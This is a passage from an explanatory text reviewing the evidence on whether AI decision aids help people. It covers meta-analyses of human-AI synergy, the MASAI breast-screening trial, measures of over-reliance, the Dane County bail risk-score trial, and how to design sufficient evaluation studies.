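People can't easily learn when to trust an aid if they never find out whether they or the aid was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. In a typical study, participants did 30 tasks in a single session with no practice and no feedback. Only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each task.

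Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the person and the AI together did better than either the person or the AI alone.

| What participants received | Results analysed | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
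| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The negative figure means that people using AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, but not necessarily worse than people alone. The positive figure is uncertain because its interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when feedback lets people learn what it indicates about the AI's reliability.

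This is a correlation between studies, and something other than feedback may explain it. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Those that gave feedback may have used different tasks or AIs, or recruited more motivated people. The correlation stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known differences one at a time, but they say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show whether it works.

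Feedback can also mislead, as it did Vinas's physicians, who saw too few untreated patients to judge the drug. In breast screening, a radiologist may soon learn whether a woman she called back has cancer, but a cancer she missed may go undetected for years. A hospital could avoid this delay by having her practise with the software on old scans with known outcomes. That would take time away from patients, and she might behave differently on practice scans.

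### The MASAI trial

All these remedies are meant to improve how a person judges a case with an aid's advice. An organisation can also use the aid to decide which cases need more human attention, an arrangement tested in few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested it with 105,934 women in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

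Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. The MASAI trial randomly assigned half the women to this standard double reading. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start, but they had to look at the images before seeing the software's marks on suspicious areas, which appeared only on examinations scored 8 or higher. They were also told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

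Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they let the AI's risk score influence radiologists to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist should need stronger evidence to call back a woman whose risk is known to be low than one whose risk is known to be high. The scores separated the women well. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 with a score of 10 and about one in 5,000 with a score of 7 or less. Those rates may exaggerate the difference if radiologists looked less carefully at women with low scores.

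That possibility was the main danger of the design, since only one person read most of the scans and she usually knew that the software had rated them low risk. To check for it, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next round. The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Its interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

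| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the radiologists saved about 970 hours of work.

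The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevented any. It does rule out an increase of more than 20%, the standard the researchers had set in advance. With AI there were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these three comparisons without testing them statistically.

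Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so with AI it was 338 ÷ (338 + 82). The improvement was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next round, and others might never have harmed the woman. Finding such harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous early cancers, which is reassuring. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

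The radiologists did not follow the software blindly, since they called back only 38.9% of the women in its top risk group. That could mean they were good at recognising false alarms or that they rejected some correct warnings. They may also have missed more of the cancers that the software missed, as Taib's readers did, but found more than enough others to make up for it. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow as radiologists get used to the system. So far, the increase in cancers found has instead grown from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full one. Hernström and colleagues think radiologists may have learned to use the AI better, partly from seeing what happened to the women they called back, but the change could also be chance.

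MASAI is the strongest evidence that a well-designed decision aid can help experts at their ordinary work. But it tested only one program, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. It also tested the whole arrangement together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk scans. Other arrangements have produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which AI in place of one of two radiologists found about 4% more cancers, and a Korean study in which AI support for single readers raised detection by about 14%.

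### The software that came before

Radiologists in the United States used an older kind of computer-aided detection for years before anyone knew whether it helped patients. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

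Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues that found that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced the software. This 34% increase could have been chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not justify using the software in screening.

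In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 American mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 that they had read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Those who worked both with and without the software had lower sensitivity when they used it. The study was not randomised, so clinics or patients may have differed, but it does not support the idea that the software's marks did no harm.

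MASAI's better results may be due to better software as well as a better division of work. The older systems typically added marks for a radiologist to consider without reducing the number of readings she had to do. MASAI's researchers limited marks to about 30% of examinations so that the marks would not distract readers or cause false alarms, and they used the software's scores to eliminate most second readings.

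Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. They have a large randomised trial to rely on, which American clinics did not have in 2002. But the trial is weaker evidence for a region that buys different software or saves money by giving high-risk scans only one reader.

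## Evidence that separates helpful from harmful assistance

A trial like MASAI tests one program in one setting. To find out whether AI helps people in general, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of many experiments. Their 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI such as image classifiers. Their October 2026 update, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the averages from both analyses as Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence intervals.

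| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of results | 370 | 171 |

On average, AI helped people considerably. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that people with AI fell short of synergy, not that they did worse than people without it.

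An AI can improve people's decisions even when it would do better alone, as one experiment in the 2024 analysis shows. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. A website that gave the AI to previously unaided staff would therefore judge 14 more reviews in every hundred correctly, and another four if it could let the AI decide alone.

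The same researchers also had people classify pictures of birds with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People working with the AI came much closer to that limit on the birds. The whole 2024 analysis shows a similar pattern, with synergy of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

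These averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. In the update, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so some of the tools may well have done harm. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits, which can happen if small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard check for missing experiments found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule them out. When they removed experiments with unusual results, the benefit over people alone fell only slightly, to 0.45, and the shortfall against the better of people or AI alone shrank to −0.20.

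The two averages in the update also come from largely different experiments, because only about one experiment in eight tested the AI alone. The researchers compare each team with whichever partner happened to score higher, which makes the comparison slightly too strict when the partners' scores are close.

AI agents did most of the work for the update, including reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. These are small samples, but the update agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

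A bigger limitation is that the averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and don't measure how people's skills change over time. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis lasted only one session.

### Whether participants could have decided better

Many experiments also give participants too little information for the results to show that people used an aid badly. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers could score decisions against a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. But only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

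Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of over-reliance. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are or exactly what its confidence scores mean.

Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings are right, and participants should follow them. If only one flight in ten is delayed, 31% of its warnings are right, and participants should book anyway. If researchers don't tell participants how often flights are delayed, and then count every wrong warning they follow as over-reliance, they are partly measuring participants' guesses about that rate.

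Even a fully informed person will sometimes follow wrong advice for good reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has decided well, even if it stays dry. If researchers score decisions only by how they turn out, they will count some sensible choices as errors and overstate people's bias.

This objection weakens claims that people are biased, but not claims that an aid did harm. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show how access to an AI changes accuracy, regardless of what the participants know. If radiologists miss more cancers with a program than without it, patients are worse off even if every radiologist made the best use of what she knew. In that case, the hospital should first tell radiologists how often the program is wrong and on which scans, since they may not need to change their habits.

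The objection also doesn't apply to some of the older evidence of automation bias, since Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always accurate. Workers often don't know how reliable their tools are, so an experiment that withholds this information may closely resemble a real workplace.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers can see how a person uses an aid by recording her first judgement, the aid's advice and her final decision, then comparing all three with the correct answer. The table shows this comparison for the invented radiologist's 1,000 scans, assuming her first judgements are as good as her unaided work used to be.

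| First judgement | Software | Final decision | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 730 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

Her rate of agreement with the software, 90%, is the easiest figure to calculate. But it is a poor measure of the software's effect on her, because it includes 730 scans that she had already read correctly and 30 on which she had already made the same mistake. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four studies. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies.

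Researchers can instead calculate separate rates for right and wrong advice:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 70 ÷ 900 ≈ 8%

The high rate of over-reliance overstates the radiologist's trust in the software, because on 30 of the 70 scans where she accepted wrong advice, she had made the same mistake before she saw it. The rate of under-reliance is also misleadingly low, because on most scans she and the software were both right from the start and she had no reason to reject its advice.

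The scans on which she and the software first disagreed tell us more. There were 240 of them:

switched to right advice = 100 ÷ 170 ≈ 59%

switched to wrong advice = 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 57%

She changed her mind almost as readily when the software was wrong as when it was right, so she can hardly tell its good advice from its bad advice. She still gains from it, because it is right in 71% of their disagreements. Telling her to trust it less would probably make her results worse. If she learned to tell the difference, and accepted 80% of its correct advice and only 20% of its wrong advice when they disagreed, she would get 922 scans right, which is more than the software's 900 and would count as synergy.

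Researchers have not settled on one way of measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. About half measured reliance by people's final decisions, as in the 70% and 8% above, and most of the others by whether people changed their first judgement. Rates of "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable across studies. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, often online workers. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from them may not apply to professionals.

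Asking for a first judgement can itself reduce over-reliance, so people may follow more wrong advice at work than they do in such a test. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning radiologists to read the same scans with or without the software. They can then measure how much the software changes accuracy on the scans it misreads, but they can't tell which radiologists changed their minds.

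### The risk scores in Dane County

All these measures require knowing the correct answer, but when a court demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a way around this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

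At a first hearing in Dane County, a court commissioner decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signature alone or must deposit cash. An experiment there tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature or cash. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the scores and the recommendation at a random half of the hearings.

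The following figures are invented, with 1,000 hearings in each half.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 600 | 590 |
| Released on a signature, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 270 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have committed no crime if the commissioner had released them on a signature. But because the hearings were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. With the score, commissioners released ten fewer of them, so they must have demanded unnecessary bail from ten more. They also released ten fewer people who went on to commit a crime. If *R* is the number of releases followed by a crime and *S* the number followed by none, then:

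change in mistakes = change in *R* − change in *S* = (−10) − (−10) = 0

The method measures the change in the number of mistakes, but not the total. It assumes that the score affects a person's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. It also assumes that seeing the score at one hearing doesn't affect decisions at others, which could easily be false if the same commissioners work with and without it. If relying on the score made them worse at judging cases without it, as AI may have done to the Polish endoscopists, the trial would make the score look better than it was. Assigning the score to some commissioners and not others would reduce this problem.

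Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when they didn't see it and about 76% when they did. The score therefore had some influence but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes.

No one in the trial let the formula decide alone, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended in every case. In the 943 hearings without the score, commissioners released 195 people on a signature whom the formula would have required to pay, and demanded cash from 89 whom it would have released. The commissioners and the formula agreed in all the other cases, so any difference in their results must come from these 284.

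Suppose a tenth of the 195 were later arrested for a violent crime, twice the rate in the trial as a whole. The formula would have been right about some 20 of them and wrong about 175, a net increase of 155 mistakes. Nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved if released. Even if none of them had committed a violent crime, the formula would have avoided only 89 mistakes, so it would still have made at least 66 more than the commissioners.

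The analysis also found that the formula alone would do worse than the commissioners at predicting violent crime, because it would demand unnecessary bail from many more people, especially non-white people. This conclusion holds if unnecessary bail is at least about a third as bad as a release that leads to a violent crime. If such a release is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail, the data don't show whether the commissioners or the formula did better.

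According to the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), commissioners released 45% of people with the second-highest score for new crime on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But across all cases, 28% of people whose commissioners saw the score were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the others. The score made no significant difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities either. A county that checked only whether its officials used the tool might have called it a success despite these results.

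Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons. The score predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to prevent little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would have behaved differently if the commissioner had made a different bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have done little to reduce crime.

### What a sufficient study contains

A study needs at least six elements to show whether an aid does more good than harm. For each one, the table gives a false conclusion that it helps prevent.

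| What the study needs | What people may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Comparable people working without the aid | The aid helps, because people who use it do well |
| The aid working alone | The person improves on the aid, because the two do well together |
| Errors as frequent as in ordinary use | The aid does net harm, because people follow many of the errors in a test full of them |
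| Real outcomes | The aid works, because people changed their decisions |
| A later test without the aid | People have learned from the aid, because their results with it have improved |
| Measures of stress and autonomy | Workers are better off, because they make fewer mistakes |

People's own impressions cannot replace a comparison with unaided work, as METR's first trial showed. The best time to collect data on unaided work is before an organisation introduces the aid, because people who depend on it may refuse to work without it.

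Testing the aid alone is often cheap. A hospital can run the software in the background without showing anyone its output, then compare the output with patients' later diagnoses. It has to repeat the test after every update. Peh and colleagues recommend the same for job tests that allow AI, and show why the AI's own score matters so much. If candidates who lack the necessary skill simply submit the AI's answer, a task reveals less about the candidate by this factor:

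1 − (AI's success rate alone ÷ candidate's success rate with AI)

If the AI succeeds 60% of the time alone and a candidate succeeds 75% of the time with it, the factor is 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.2. The task then gives a fifth as much information about the candidate's skill as a task the AI could never do alone.

Studies that keep an aid's errors at a realistic rate need many cases. An aid that is wrong on 2% of cases, for example, makes about 50 errors in 2,500 cases. Researchers could save time by planting extra errors in a separate test and weighting the results by the real error rate, but they would still have to confirm the result in ordinary work.

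The final outcomes of people's actions can take years to appear, and Campagner and colleagues note that there is still little evidence that AI significantly improves them. In the meantime, researchers can compare decisions with the judgement of independent experts, as Agarwal and colleagues did with X-rays. This shows whether the aid brings decisions closer to those of experts, but not whether patients live longer.

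The later test without the aid also needs a comparison group, because people's skills can change for reasons unrelated to the aid. The test should include some cases that the aid usually gets wrong, since those are the cases where people most need their own skill. Researchers should also ask both groups about stress and autonomy before one group starts using the aid and again months later. Workers are more likely to answer honestly if their managers can't see individual replies.

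A network of 20 breast-screening departments could combine all six elements. Ten departments, chosen by lot, would get the software now and the other ten would get it in two years. In the waiting departments, the software would run without showing radiologists its results, so researchers could compare its accuracy with that of unaided radiologists reading the same women's scans. They would follow the women in all 20 departments for later cancers and survey the staff at the start and the end. Before the second ten departments got the software, every radiologist would read the same set of old scans without it.

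Even this study, like MASAI, might be too small to show whether AI reduces interval cancers. With only twenty departments, chance could also put most of the best ones in the same group. The network could reduce that risk by pairing similar departments before drawing lots.

A single hospital could more simply withhold the software from a random tenth of scans for as long as the software is in use. It would then have a continuous record of how accurately radiologists read scans with and without the software, and might notice if an update made the software worse. The record would also show whether the radiologists' unaided accuracy fell over the years. To find out whether the software caused the decline, the hospital would have to compare its radiologists with others who had never used it.
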